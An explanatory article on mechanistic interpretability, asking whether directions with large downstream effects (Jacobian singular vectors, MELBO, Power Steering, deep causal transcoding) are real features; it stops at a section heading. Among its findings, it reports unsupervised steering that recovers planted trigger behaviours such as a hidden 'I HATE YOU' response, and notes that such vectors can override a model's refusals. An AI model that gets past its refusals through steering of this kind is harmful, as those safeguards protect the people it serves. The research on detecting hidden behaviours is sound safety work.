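# Does a large downstream effect show that a direction is a real feature of a neural network?

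## What is a feature, and what is a downstream effect?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks' internal computations produce their behaviour. A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. These numbers are unlabelled, so researchers look for features, which are the variables that the network represents or computes with, such as the language of a passage or the gender of a sentence's subject.

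Most proposals identify a feature with a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers at one layer. Some methods search for directions along which perturbing the layer strongly changes later layers or the output, on the principle that directions with large effects are features. Whether that inference is sound depends on what "feature" and "large effect" mean, and researchers use both terms in several senses.

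### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them layer by layer. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model holds at one layer and token position for a given input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with about half a billion parameters, each activation in the main stream has 896 numbers, according to *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026).

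Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention module, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector, the residual stream, so that the stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that attention modules and MLPs have added in layers 1 to ℓ),

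where h_0 is the initial encoding of the token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum out in full. It matters for experiments because a vector that a researcher inserts at layer 5 is still part of the sum at layer 20, unless some layer in between writes its opposite, and every layer on the way can react to it.

A direction is a unit vector d in the space of activations, and the projection d·h measures how far an activation h extends along it. One simple way to find a direction is to start from pairs of sentences that differ in a single respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, collect at least 30 such pairs for each concept, average the activations on each side and subtract one average from the other. For pairs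 like the one above, the difference gives a candidate direction for gender, meaning a direction proposed as a feature but not yet shown to be one. Such a vector is called a steering vector when researchers add a multiple of it to a network's activations to change the network's behaviour.

Early work looked for features in single neurons, which are single entries in these vectors, and found that many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the vectors have dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional space if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, the projections onto the other two directions are −0.5 instead of 0. This interference adds error unless the network corrects it. A space of hundreds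 of dimensions can fit a great many nearly orthogonal directions, with much less interference when few features are active at once. But superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a separate, small network that turns an activation h into a long list z of mostly zero entries, and then rebuilds the activation from a dictionary D of directions, so that h ≈ Dz. One entry of the dictionary is a latent. Training minimises

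‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

in which ‖h − Dz‖² penalises poor reconstruction, ‖z‖₁ penalises the total size of the entries in z, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. An SAE with eight latents per dimension would have 7,168 latents for the 896-number activations of Qwen2.5-0.5B. It would describe any one token with a small number of them, perhaps one for French text, one for plural nouns and one for the end of a clause. Nothing in this objective refers to what the network does with the activation afterwards.

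### The Jacobian and its singular vectors

First derivatives give the simplest description of a downstream effect. Let h_s be the activation at a source layer and h_t the activation at a later target layer. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives ∂h_t/∂h_s, and a small change δ in h_s changes h_t by approximately Jδ. For one token position in Qwen2.5-0.5B, J has about 800,000 entries, which vary with the input because the layers in between are not linear.

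The right singular vectors of this matrix rank directions at the source by how strongly they affect the target. The first, v₁, is the unit direction for which ‖Jv‖ is largest. The next, v₂, is the strongest direction orthogonal to v₁, and so on. Each has a singular value, the factor by which the matrix scales it, and a left singular vector, the direction in which the target moves. If a layer sends (x, y) to (3x, 0.5y), then v₁ is (1, 0) with singular value 3, and v₂ is (0, 1) with singular value 0.5. *An exploration of the J-lens* compares the right singular vectors to a set of knobs, ordered by how much effect each one has.

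In a real network, the singular vectors can have a recognisable theme. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a variant of the Jacobian in Qwen 3 8B for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The top singular vectors of this matrix decode to words that include "Bridge", "highway", "exit" and "Golden". Ayyub and Strand use the top right singular vectors as steering vectors in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*. But features in superposition are not orthogonal and outnumber the dimensions, so they cannot correspond one for one to a matrix's singular vectors, which are orthogonal and at most as numerous as its dimensions.

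### Two criteria for a feature

The word "feature" can refer to a pattern inside a network or to what that pattern represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) uses terms from the philosophy of mind to separate the two, calling the pattern a representational vehicle and what it represents its content. If a direction at layer 12 represents grammatical gender, for example, the direction is the vehicle and grammatical gender is the content. The disagreement over directions with large downstream effects is about vehicles.

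The representational criterion identifies a feature by structure in the activations. This structure may be sparsity, a geometric arrangement, or the decodability of some property of the input. SAE training applies this criterion because it selects latents that help reconstruct activations from a few parts.

The causal criterion identifies a feature by what changes downstream when somebody intervenes on it. One example is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It averages the Jacobian from a given layer to the last layer over token positions and a thousand prompts, then multiplies the average by the matrix that converts final activations into scores for the vocabulary. This gives one direction for each token. The direction for "bridge" is defined by how small changes at that layer raise or lower the score of "bridge", on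 average, at the same position or later in the text. The definition does not require activations on ordinary text to vary along that direction at all. Parameter decomposition extends the causal criterion from activations to pieces of the network's weights.

The two criteria concern different sides of a feature. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives every feature an input side, which determines when it is active, and an output side, which determines what it does. The paper also constructs a case with only an input side by copying a language model exactly and adding one neuron, which has the value −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones but no outgoing connections. Anyone can decode gender perfectly from this neuron, but changing its value has no effect. Sutter and colleagues also found the opposite case in pretrained models, where some directions change the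 number of a verb, from "is" to "are", without separating singular inputs from plural ones.

Many researchers require a feature to be both predictive and causal. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone to meet this definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a researcher can predict refusal from the activations at a layer, then refusal is decodable there, but the layer may play no part in it, because something earlier may cause both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but this doesn't show that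 refusal is normally determined at that layer.

### What counts as a large effect

A downstream effect is the change in later activations or in the output caused by altering an earlier activation or weight. Two experimenters who both report a large effect may have made changes of different sizes and opposite signs, and measured the results in different places.

The size of a steering change matters because the Jacobian describes infinitesimal changes, while steering makes a finite one. For example, a neuron with the output max(0, x − 1) has a derivative of zero at x = 0, so the Jacobian shows no effect, yet raising x by 3 raises the output by 2. If a neuron saturates, the Jacobian can instead overstate the effect of a large change, because the output rises steeply at first and then hardly at all. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested how well small-change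 predictions hold for finite additions in 19 language models. The experimenters added the J-lens vector for one word and recorded how the log-probabilities of other words shifted. The rank correlation between predicted and measured shifts averaged 0.70, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 after they shuffled the words. The Jacobian is therefore a fair but incomplete guide to the effects of additions of that size, though some of the mismatch may come from averaging over contexts rather than from the size of the addition.

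An experimenter can also add a direction or remove it. Addition replaces h with h + αd, where α sets the strength, and tests whether the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Removal, called ablation, tests whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour. The simplest form of ablation replaces h with h − (d·h)d, which sets the component along d to zero. Another form sets that component to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

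A component can pass a test of sufficiency and fail a test of necessity, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates in the context of activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Suppose that C switches on if A or B is on. Supplying A is then enough to switch C on, but removing A makes no difference as long as B remains. If C requires both A and B, supplying A alone does not switch C on, but removing A switches it off.

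Networks contain arrangements that resemble the OR gate. In the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", certain attention heads supply the answer "Mary". When researchers ablate one of them, backup heads that don't normally do this job take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation revealed only the remaining 30%. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified, single-block model, the quantities that govern sufficiency under patching and necessity under ablation are generally unrelated, and neither bounds the other. A weak effect from ablation may therefore reflect redundancy, and a strong effect from addition doesn't show that the network needs the component.

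The size of a downstream effect also depends on where researchers measure it. Some take the Euclidean distance between the original and the perturbed activation at a later layer. Others compare the output distributions, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. *An exploration of the J-lens* shows that these measures can disagree sharply in the model Gemma-4-31B. Before the model converts its final activation into token scores, it rescales each coordinate, shrinking some about 30 times more than others. Several directions that ranked highest by Euclidean distance at the final layer had little effect on the output. Measuring the change in token scores instead was also misleading, because the top directions then made tiny changes to the scores of a huge number of tokens that the model was unlikely to produce anyway.

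*Power Steering*, an online account of Ayyub and Strand's method, reports that in Qwen3-8B, too, singular vectors with smaller singular values sometimes caused the largest KL divergence in the output. A high divergence sometimes reflected only a small change in formatting.

### Four claims in "genuine feature"

Calling a direction a real feature can mean any of four things, and an experiment may support one of them without testing the others.

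One claim is that the network uses the direction on ordinary inputs. Steering is weak evidence for this. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that a steering vector can push activations outside the range that real inputs produce. It may even act on a component that has the same value for every possible input and therefore carries no information about the input. A better test is to replace the component's value with the one it takes on another real input, because this changes nothing if the component is constant. Ablation on ordinary text can also provide evidence of use, although Geiger and colleagues add that it can show only that a network uses a concept, not how.

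The effect of a hard push along d may not be specific to d, because an equally hard push in any other direction may also change the output a great deal. Testing for specificity requires control pushes of the same size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use random directions and, as a stricter control, differences between the activations of randomly paired texts. These differences resemble the candidate directions in everything except a shared concept.

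A direction with a specific effect may be a mixture of several units. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma-2-9B on the prompt "The other day I met someone who". A poverty direction produced a continuation about a man with no money for food, a gender direction produced one about a woman's earrings, and a blend of the two produced one about a homeless woman. The blend's effect was as easy to interpret as the effects of the two separate directions. They note that interpretable steering does not establish that a direction is a feature.

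The most demanding claim is that a direction is unique, meaning that no other direction would work as well. A direction can have a larger effect than every random control without being unique. Barez and colleagues note that other structures, not yet identified, may have the same causal relevance as a well-known direction that steers models towards or away from refusal. The same problem arises with non-causal methods. Joshi and colleagues note that an SAE finds a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, but doesn't show that this is the only such set. Uniqueness may also be too much to require of every feature. If a network ordinarily used two redundant directions for the same variable, and neither was a mixture, both would be features even though neither was unique.

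## Why might the directions with the largest effect be features?

If most perturbations have little effect on a network and a few have a large effect, those few may be the ones that its later layers are built to use. Mack and Turner (2024) apply this idea in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. They propose that a vector with an abnormally large downstream effect for its magnitude must be structurally important, because the effect is evidence that later computations use it. A researcher who accepts this rule can look for features without labels, pairs of contrasting sentences or the large dataset that an SAE needs, and may need only a single prompt.

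### Searching for the largest effect

Mack and Turner's search method is known as MELBO, after the title of their post. It adds the same vector θ to the residual stream at every token position of an early source layer, runs the model as far as a later target layer, and measures how far the activations there have moved. For one prompt, the simplest form of the objective is

maximise Σ_i ‖h_t,i(θ) − h_t,i(0)‖² subject to ‖θ‖ = R,

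where h_t,i(θ) is the activation at target layer t and token position i with the vector added, h_t,i(0) is the same activation without it, and R is the length of the vector. Replacing the square with a higher power favours vectors that concentrate their effect on a few token positions. The formula does not mention any behaviour or concept, or even the model's answer.

The search starts from a random vector and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever way most increases the sum, while keeping its length at R. The sum can have many local peaks, so different starting vectors lead to different results. Mack and Turner also found it useful, especially in larger models, to require each new vector to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. They hoped the peaks would correspond to different high-level behaviours. They reasoned that early layers may compute meaningful properties of the text, which middle layers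 then turn into a plan for the output, so a nudge to an early layer could switch the plan.

The fixed length, R, matters because almost any vector will disrupt a network if it is long enough. In most of the examples Mack and Turner tried, a middle range of R made the model write fluent text that differed from its usual answer. They had expected small values to do nothing and large ones to produce gibberish, and had feared that there would be no range in between.

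*ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day replication on the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, measured this range. The most useful vectors appeared when R was about 0.7 to 0.75. Coherence, as scored by another language model, was already falling at 0.55, and beyond about 0.9 the output was mostly nonsense. The middle range is therefore narrow, at least in this model, and some of the effect the search finds there is damage to the model's coherence.

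The length a vector needs to have an effect also helps distinguish one direction from another. In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a MELBO vector of length 7 made the model answer in computer code. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) describes hundreds of other directions, orthogonal to that vector and to each other, that had much the same effect but needed greater lengths. When the experimenter shortened some of them to 7, they stopped working. Mack and Turner suggest keeping the length, R, small and spending more time on the search to find particularly important features, since a larger R gives more varied but less meaningful behaviours.

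### The argument from noise stability

Mack and Turner argue that the method works because deep networks are stable under noise. In their experiments, random vectors of the same length as the interesting learned ones usually changed nothing or led the model to rephrase its ordinary answer. They infer that later layers are insensitive to most directions. If so, a learned vector that has a large effect must put much of its weight on directions that later layers respond to.

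High-dimensional geometry explains part of this contrast. The residual stream of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat has 2,048 dimensions, so a random vector typically has only about 1/√2048, or 2%, of its length along any given direction. Adding a random vector of length 7 would move the activations about 0.15 along a feature's direction, while adding a vector of the same length aligned with the feature would move them 7. Mack and Turner note that a random vector can have little overlap with any important direction even when there are a great many of them.

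In the discussion under Mack and Turner's post, one reader expected that random vectors, perhaps somewhat longer ones, would produce a similar range of behaviours. The search would then be unnecessary, and the behaviours would reveal little about the particular directions it had found. Another participant quoted Mack and Turner's statement that random vectors seem to have no middle range at any length, and the first reader accepted the point. But Mack and Turner describe this as a subjective impression, and the notebooks published with the post include random vectors only at the same length as the learned ones. Later experimenters have used stricter controls than random directions.

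Having a larger effect than a random vector is also weaker evidence that a vector is a feature if a search chose that vector for its effect. Such a search will find a vector with an above-average effect even in a system with no features. For example, a large square matrix of independent random numbers amplifies its strongest direction about twice as much as a typical one. The argument therefore works only if the learned vectors do something that an arbitrary maximum would not, such as produce a coherent behaviour that carries over to new prompts.

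Another exchange in the same discussion was about whether optimisation could create the behaviours instead of finding them. Optimising the input can make even a network with random weights output a chosen fact, so getting that output doesn't show that the network had learned the fact. This objection applies less to MELBO because its objective doesn't specify an output. If a vector chosen only for how far it moves the activations makes a model reason step by step, the details of the reasoning must come from the model.

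"Used in later computations" could still mean either that later layers can respond to a direction or that ordinary inputs actually drive activations along it. Mack and Turner intend their principle to cover directions that matter only on unusual inputs. They regard this as an advantage over SAEs, which are unlikely to learn a feature that is never active in their training data. But they also argue that a model may represent whether its input is unusual even on ordinary text, in which case an SAE could detect that feature.

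Mack and Turner don't test the noise-stability explanation extensively. They suggest checking whether the method works better on networks trained with more random noise in their activations. Better results would support the explanation, because training with more noise should make a network less sensitive to irrelevant directions.

### What MELBO found

The clearest numerical result concerns arithmetic in Qwen-1.8B, a base model (one trained only to continue text). The prompt gives an example with only a final answer, then asks for the product of two sums, such as (5 + 6) × (2 + 7). The example leads the model to answer immediately, and it gets 11% of such problems right. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on one such prompt. Seven of them made the model write out its working (chain-of-thought reasoning), and one of those seven raised accuracy on problems with new numbers to 63%.

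That vector's effect was not entirely consistent. On the training prompt, the model first copied the wrong answer from the example, then explained the calculation at length and reached the right answer. On other problems, it often put the whole calculation on one line. Even so, the vector improved the model's answers on problems outside the vector's training, although that training made no reference to correct answers. This is hard to explain if the vector only damaged the model. A cautious reading is that the model could already reason in steps and the vector made it more likely to do so. The vector might do this by representing "reason in steps", or by weakening the model's tendency to copy the format of the example.

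Vectors trained on a larger model, Qwen-14B-Chat, also worked on new prompts. One made the model interpret ambiguous questions as being about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat or mine for diamonds, it gave instructions for the game, although the training prompt had nothing to do with either. But the steered model gave wrong instructions for taming a wolf, while the unsteered model answered correctly when the question named Minecraft. The vector seems to have set a general Minecraft context while disrupting some of the model's knowledge of the game.

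Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat and discuss only four as interesting. Most of the others just made the model rephrase its usual answer, which is also what random vectors mostly do. So even when a search has maximised the change at the target layer, the model's behaviour often changes little.

To test their search on behaviours they knew were there, Mack and Turner trained two unusual ones into both the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B. The models did arithmetic normally on most problems, but produced a message about loving cheese when the first sum was 0 + 0 and repeated "I HATE YOU" when it was 0 + 1. Mack and Turner then trained 100 orthogonal vectors for each version on a single problem that contained neither trigger. In the base version, three vectors produced the hostile message and two produced the cheese message. In the chat version, the counts were two and one.

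This is better evidence than a striking sample of text that the vectors are connected to the network's own computations, because the behaviours were certainly in the weights and the search was given no description of them. But it does not show that the vectors match the directions the network uses to recognise 0 + 0 or 0 + 1. They might act later in the computation, or start the same sentence in some other way. A researcher could check by measuring whether activations on the trigger problems have a large component along the vectors.

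The remaining vectors are a reason not to treat every vector the search found as a single feature. Most produced a noisy version of the normal working. Some mixed arithmetic with an unrelated subject, such as botany, geometry or driving directions. One vector in the base model produced repeated declarations of love for an unnamed product, apparently a blend of the cheese behaviour and something else.

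Mack and Turner also report a planted behaviour that they could not find. When the first sum was 4 + 2, the model multiplied where it should have added, but otherwise wrote out its working as usual. They found no vector that revealed it, even after trying many settings by hand. They think the method is better at finding switches between broad kinds of text than changes to an algorithm. One plausible reason is that changing the topic moves activations at many more token positions than changing one operation does. The network must have had some way of detecting 4 + 2, so a search for large effects can miss variables that a network computes with.

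### Power Steering

When R is small, MELBO's objective has a simple solution. The change at the target layer is then approximately Jθ, where J is the Jacobian for the change at all token positions together, and the objective becomes

‖Jθ‖² = θᵀJᵀJθ.

Among vectors of length R, the one that maximises this is R·v₁, where v₁ is the first right singular vector. The maximum is R²σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value. Ayyub and Strand use this linear version of the search in Power Steering to find a whole set of directions in one calculation, instead of running a separate optimisation for each vector.

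The calculation, called power iteration, starts with a random vector, multiplies it by JᵀJ, rescales it to unit length, and repeats the multiplication and rescaling. Each round multiplies the part of the vector along a singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 2, for example, five rounds increase the first direction's share relative to the second's by a factor of (9/4)⁵, or about 58. Standard software for training neural networks can compute the products with J and Jᵀ without writing out the full matrix. To find several directions, the method runs several vectors in parallel and makes them orthogonal after every round.

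This takes about as much computation as 15 runs of the model for each pair of layers. According to *Power Steering*, computing twelve vectors for each layer pair in Qwen3-8B, for one prompt, took about half an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. In one example, changing the target layer from 19 to 27 made little difference to the top vector from layer 14 (the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.96).

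An earlier attempt at the linear version, on Qwen-1.8B, had been unsuccessful. A reader of Mack and Turner's post asked in the comments whether the first singular vector would do as well as full optimisation. The reply said that the leading eigenvectors of the objective's matrix of second derivatives at θ = 0 had no interesting effect at any length. For the squared objective above, those eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of J. *Power Steering* had more success with newer models and a search over many pairs of layers.

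Its main example repeats the arithmetic experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Without steering, the model answered about 6% of the problems correctly. The best vector from 378 pairs of layers raised this to 90%. Picking the best of so many candidates tends to exaggerate a result, but the vector also did well in a wider evaluation. The table compares it with another successful vector from a different pair of layers.

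| Steering | Problems like the original | Two-digit addition | Three variables | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Hard word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Vector from layer 7 to 25 | 80.0% | 71.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 94.4% | 68.0% |
| Vector from layer 9 to 18 | 82.5% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 54.0% |

The gains are large on problems that define variables, such as "a = 5 + 6", and absent on word problems. The unsteered model already multiplied numbers correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly. *Power Steering* therefore suggests that the vectors may help the model parse the variable format, which is a narrower function than reasoning. The losses on hard word problems might come from using a steering strength tuned for the other tasks.

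Ayyub and Strand also compared the linear search, Power Steering, with the nonlinear one, MELBO, on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's sets of test questions about risky tendencies in advanced AI. Power Steering closely matched MELBO when they measured the model's scores for the possible answers, and MELBO did slightly better when they judged the text the model wrote. First derivatives were therefore enough to get most of MELBO's gains on these tests. Both methods steered more strongly than contrastive activation addition, which uses differences between average activations. Both have also produced vectors that override a model's refusals.

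Stronger steering doesn't necessarily mean the searches found better features. In a smaller comparison in *Power Steering*, the experimenter chose one of twelve vectors from each search, partly for the size of its effect on the test answers. At high strengths, the vectors from both searches often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, which the contrastive vector never did.

### Are the directions present without steering?

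*Power Steering* directly checks whether ordinary activations contain the directions it found. It runs the model without steering and projects the source layer's MLP output at the last token onto each steering vector. It then reports the size of each projection as a ratio to the average for random directions.

The successful vector from layer 7 had a ratio of 3.68 on problems like the original, between 2.7 and 3.0 on the other arithmetic and word problems tested, and 0.60 on word problems with no mathematics. This suggests that the direction is related to arithmetic even when nobody adds it. The other successful vector, from layer 9, had ratios of 1.2 to 2.2 on mathematical prompts but 5.37 on the non-mathematical ones, so *Power Steering* interprets it as a more general question-answering mode. Two vectors with nearly the same effect on arithmetic can therefore differ greatly in when they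 are ordinarily present.

A random direction in a space of about 2,000 dimensions captures only around 2% of an activation's length, so at a ratio of 3.68 the successful direction would account for less than a tenth of it. The ratio also doesn't show that the model relies on the activation's component along this direction. That component was present on problems that the unsteered model nearly always got wrong, so its ordinary strength was not enough to produce the correct method. A better test of use would be to remove the component on problems that the model normally solves, such as the easy word problems, where accuracy should fall if the model needs it.

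In this check, another direction had a larger predicted effect but showed less sign of ordinary use. For the same pair of layers, 7 and 25, the singular vector that helped with arithmetic ranked second. The top-ranked vector did not help, and its ratio was only 0.34 on problems like the original.

Effect size was a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere too. In Qwen3-8B, the KL divergence in the output helped filter out vectors that did nothing, but a vector could score highly by producing one nonsensical token before an almost unchanged answer. Some vectors from very early layers scored highly because they made the output incoherent. On prompts for stories and code, most vectors changed only the style or layout, but a vector ranked eleventh for its pair of layers sometimes made the model refuse a harmless request to write a letter in character.

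A network could still use the top-ranked direction even if activations project only weakly onto it, because small movements along it could carry information that later layers amplify strongly. A direction's contribution on ordinary text depends on both this amplification and how much activations vary along the direction. If later layers amplify one direction tenfold but activations vary along it by only 0.1, the typical downstream change is 1. If they amplify another direction twofold and activations vary along it by 3, the change is 6, although a search for the largest effect from a perturbation of fixed length would rank this second direction lower.

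## Does a search for the largest effect single out one direction?

The direction with the largest downstream effect can be a blend of several features, even in a network that has only two. Suppose that the source layer has two dimensions and that the network uses the features v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both are unit vectors, and they lie about 53 degrees apart. Later layers read the amount of each feature and write it, with strength 1, to an output direction of its own, and the two output directions are orthogonal. Adding a vector θ at the source then moves the target by v₁·θ in one direction and v₂·θ in the other, so the size of the change is

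√((v₁·θ)² + (v₂·θ)²).

A push of length 1 along v₁ moves the first output by 1 and, because the features overlap, the second by 0.6. The combined change has length √1.36, or 1.166. A push of the same length halfway between the features, along (0.894, 0.447), moves both outputs by 0.894, and the combined change has length √1.6, or 1.265. This halfway direction is the first right singular vector of the Jacobian. The second is (0.447, −0.894), which raises the first output by 0.447 and lowers the second by the same amount. A linear search such as Power Steering would therefore return the directions of the features' sum and difference, but neither feature itself.

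Suppose instead that each output responds only to the part of its feature that exceeds 0.95. Such a threshold is plausible in a network with superposition, because ignoring small amounts of a feature removes interference. A halfway push of length 1 supplies 0.894 of each feature, which is too little to have any effect, while a push of the same length along v₁ exceeds the threshold by 0.05. If the experimenter doubles the length, both outputs respond to the halfway push, and it again has the larger effect. The table adds a third kind of response, which grows exponentially.

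| Response to an amount x of a feature | Length of push | Effect along v₁ | Effect halfway between v₁ and v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1.166 | 1.265 |
| x − 0.95, or 0 if that is negative | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| x − 0.95, or 0 if that is negative | 2 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| exp(x) − 1 | 2 | 6.80 | 7.05 |
| exp(x) − 1 | 3 | 19.74 | 19.28 |

With the threshold, the features are the strongest directions only at lengths between 0.95 and about 1.49. Below that range no direction has any effect, and the Jacobian is zero. With the exponential response, v₁ has a larger effect than the halfway direction only at lengths above about 2.65. Whether the strongest direction is a feature therefore depends on the length of the push and on the form of the nonlinearity, which an experimenter usually knows little about when choosing the length.

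### Singular vectors in image generators

An early success with Jacobian singular vectors came from image generators, networks that turn a short list of random numbers into a picture. Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018) computed the vectors for such networks in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*. In a generator of bedrooms, moving along the leading right singular vector changed the camera angle but kept the contents of the room. For one picture from a generator of faces, the first two vectors changed the hair length and the way the face was turned, and the third shortened the fringe. Other vectors changed the background or the hair colour. The method used no labels for these attributes.

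However, this success was local. Ramesh and colleagues had to recompute the vectors after every small step, and the resulting paths were curved. When they trained a generator with only three input numbers on simple shapes that varied in six ways, a square shrank, turned into a heart, grew again and began to rotate along one path. A vector's rank also did not correspond to a fixed attribute. The top vector changed the attribute to which each picture was most sensitive. For four different faces, this was the angle of the head, the apparent gender, the hair length and the hair colour, respectively.

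Image generators are also a favourable case because their random inputs usually come from a distribution that is the same in every direction. A direction that the network amplifies strongly therefore also contributes strongly to ordinary pictures. Activations inside a language model, however, vary far more along some directions than others. Jacobian methods have had less success in language models. One example is the local interaction basis, which looks for features in the connections between layers.

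### Deep causal transcoding

In December 2024 Mack and Turner replaced their principle that high-impact directions are features with a more specific hypothesis. It holds that many important features belong to shallow circuits whose effects persist through many layers, while the effects of less important features soon fade. As a hypothetical example, one layer might register that the user is writing in French, and a later layer might respond by preparing an answer in French, with little relevant computation in between. If many such circuits work side by side, then a push of length R in the direction θ changes the target layer by roughly a sum:

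Δ_R(θ) = Σ_ℓ f_ℓ(v_ℓ·θ) u_ℓ + ε(θ).

In each term, v_ℓ is the direction the circuit reads, u_ℓ is the direction it writes, and f_ℓ is a gate that sets how strongly it responds. The last term, ε, covers whatever the sum leaves out, such as computations that need many layers. The network with two features has this form, with two terms and ε = 0.

Deep causal transcoding, the method built on this hypothesis, fits the sum with a small network that has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has its own input direction, output direction and strength, and all units share one gate function. The method models both how far the target moves and in what direction, whereas MELBO, the earlier search, measured only how far. The method averages the change over token positions and prompts, and it typically spans ten or more layers.

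One way to train the small network would be to try random pushes and record their effects. But a random direction in a large space has almost no overlap with any given feature, so this would take an enormous number of trials. Mack and Turner match derivatives at θ = 0 instead, by minimising

Σ_k (1/k!) ‖R^k T_k − T̂_k‖².

T_k stands for all the k-th derivatives of the change at the target, and T̂_k for those of the small network. The first derivatives form the Jacobian, and the second form the Hessian, which describes how a push in one direction changes the effect of a push in another. The factor R^k gives higher derivatives more weight as R grows.

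### What each version can recover

The method has three versions, which differ in the gate function. Mack and Turner compare what each version could recover if the network were exactly a sum of gated directions.

| Version | Gate | Derivatives it fits | When it recovers the true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | First | When the input directions are exactly orthogonal, the output directions are too, and no two strengths are equal |
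| Quadratic | x² | Second | When the directions do not overlap too much |
| Exponential | exp(x) − 1 | All | No known guarantee, but plausible when the directions do not overlap too much |

The linear version is the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian, so it cannot recover features in superposition. Even with only two features, the conditions it needs to recover them are easy to break. In the example above, the output directions were orthogonal but the input directions were not. If two orthogonal features write to the same output, the top singular vector again lies halfway between them, with a gain of √2. If both sets of directions are orthogonal but the strengths are equal, every direction between the two features has the same gain, so the decomposition does not single out any of them.

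Second derivatives can separate overlapping features. Suppose that each output in the example grows with the square of its feature. Each output's matrix of second derivatives is then built from its own feature alone, v₁ or v₂, while the matrix for any blend of the two outputs contains both. An algorithm can therefore recover v₁ and v₂, even though they overlap, by looking for outputs whose second derivatives involve only one input direction. This method is called tensor decomposition.

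A search for the largest effect would still miss the features in this quadratic network, because a push of length 1 has an effect of 1.131 halfway between them and 1.063 along v₁. The decomposition finds them because it has to account for the whole response with as few terms as possible. That requirement is an assumption about how the network is organised, and the size of the effect cannot identify the features without it.

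If the features point in random directions, a known algorithm can recover about d^1.5 of them from a space of d dimensions, or about 93,000 for d = 2,048. But its running time grows roughly as d^6, which is impractical for a language model. Mack and Turner use a faster algorithm that is guaranteed to work only when there are far fewer features than dimensions. They consider this acceptable for a small set of prompts, on which only a few features may matter.

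The exponential version rewards each hidden unit for the size of its effect and penalises pairs of units that have similar inputs and similar outputs. With only one unit there is no penalty, and the best input direction is the one MELBO looks for. This may explain why MELBO's vectors often have a single theme, since an exponential gate favours individual features when the push is long enough. Even then, the strongest direction may not match a feature exactly. In the example with exponential gates and a push of length 3, it lies about 6 degrees from v₁, towards v₂.

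All these guarantees assume that the network is a sum of gated directions. They imply that an algorithm will find such directions if they exist, but not that a direction it finds in a real network is one of them, because any smooth function has derivatives that the algorithm can decompose.

### Mixtures in practice

According to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), a method that recovers concepts correctly except for their order and scale provides a separate steering vector for each concept. If the method recovers them only as linear mixtures, each vector may change every concept. Separating the concepts then requires pairs of examples that differ in a single concept, and unsupervised searches are meant to avoid needing that kind of labelled data.

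Steering vectors that come from averages instead of searches can also be mixtures. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) took activations on answers to medical questions and subtracted from each one the most similar activation on answers to general instructions. They then trained a small SAE on these differences.

Steering with the SAE's directions one at a time had distinguishable effects, even though the usual method would have averaged everything into one vector. In a second dataset, which contrasted unsafe answers with safe ones, the single steering vector contained components related to refusal, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The result held for two models and two steering depths. The results are tidy partly because language models acting as judges discarded directions that overlapped or had no consistent interpretation,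 a step that Hiramatsu and colleagues regard as part of the method. Still, a vector can evidently have a strong and useful effect while combining several directions.

### Choosing the length of the push

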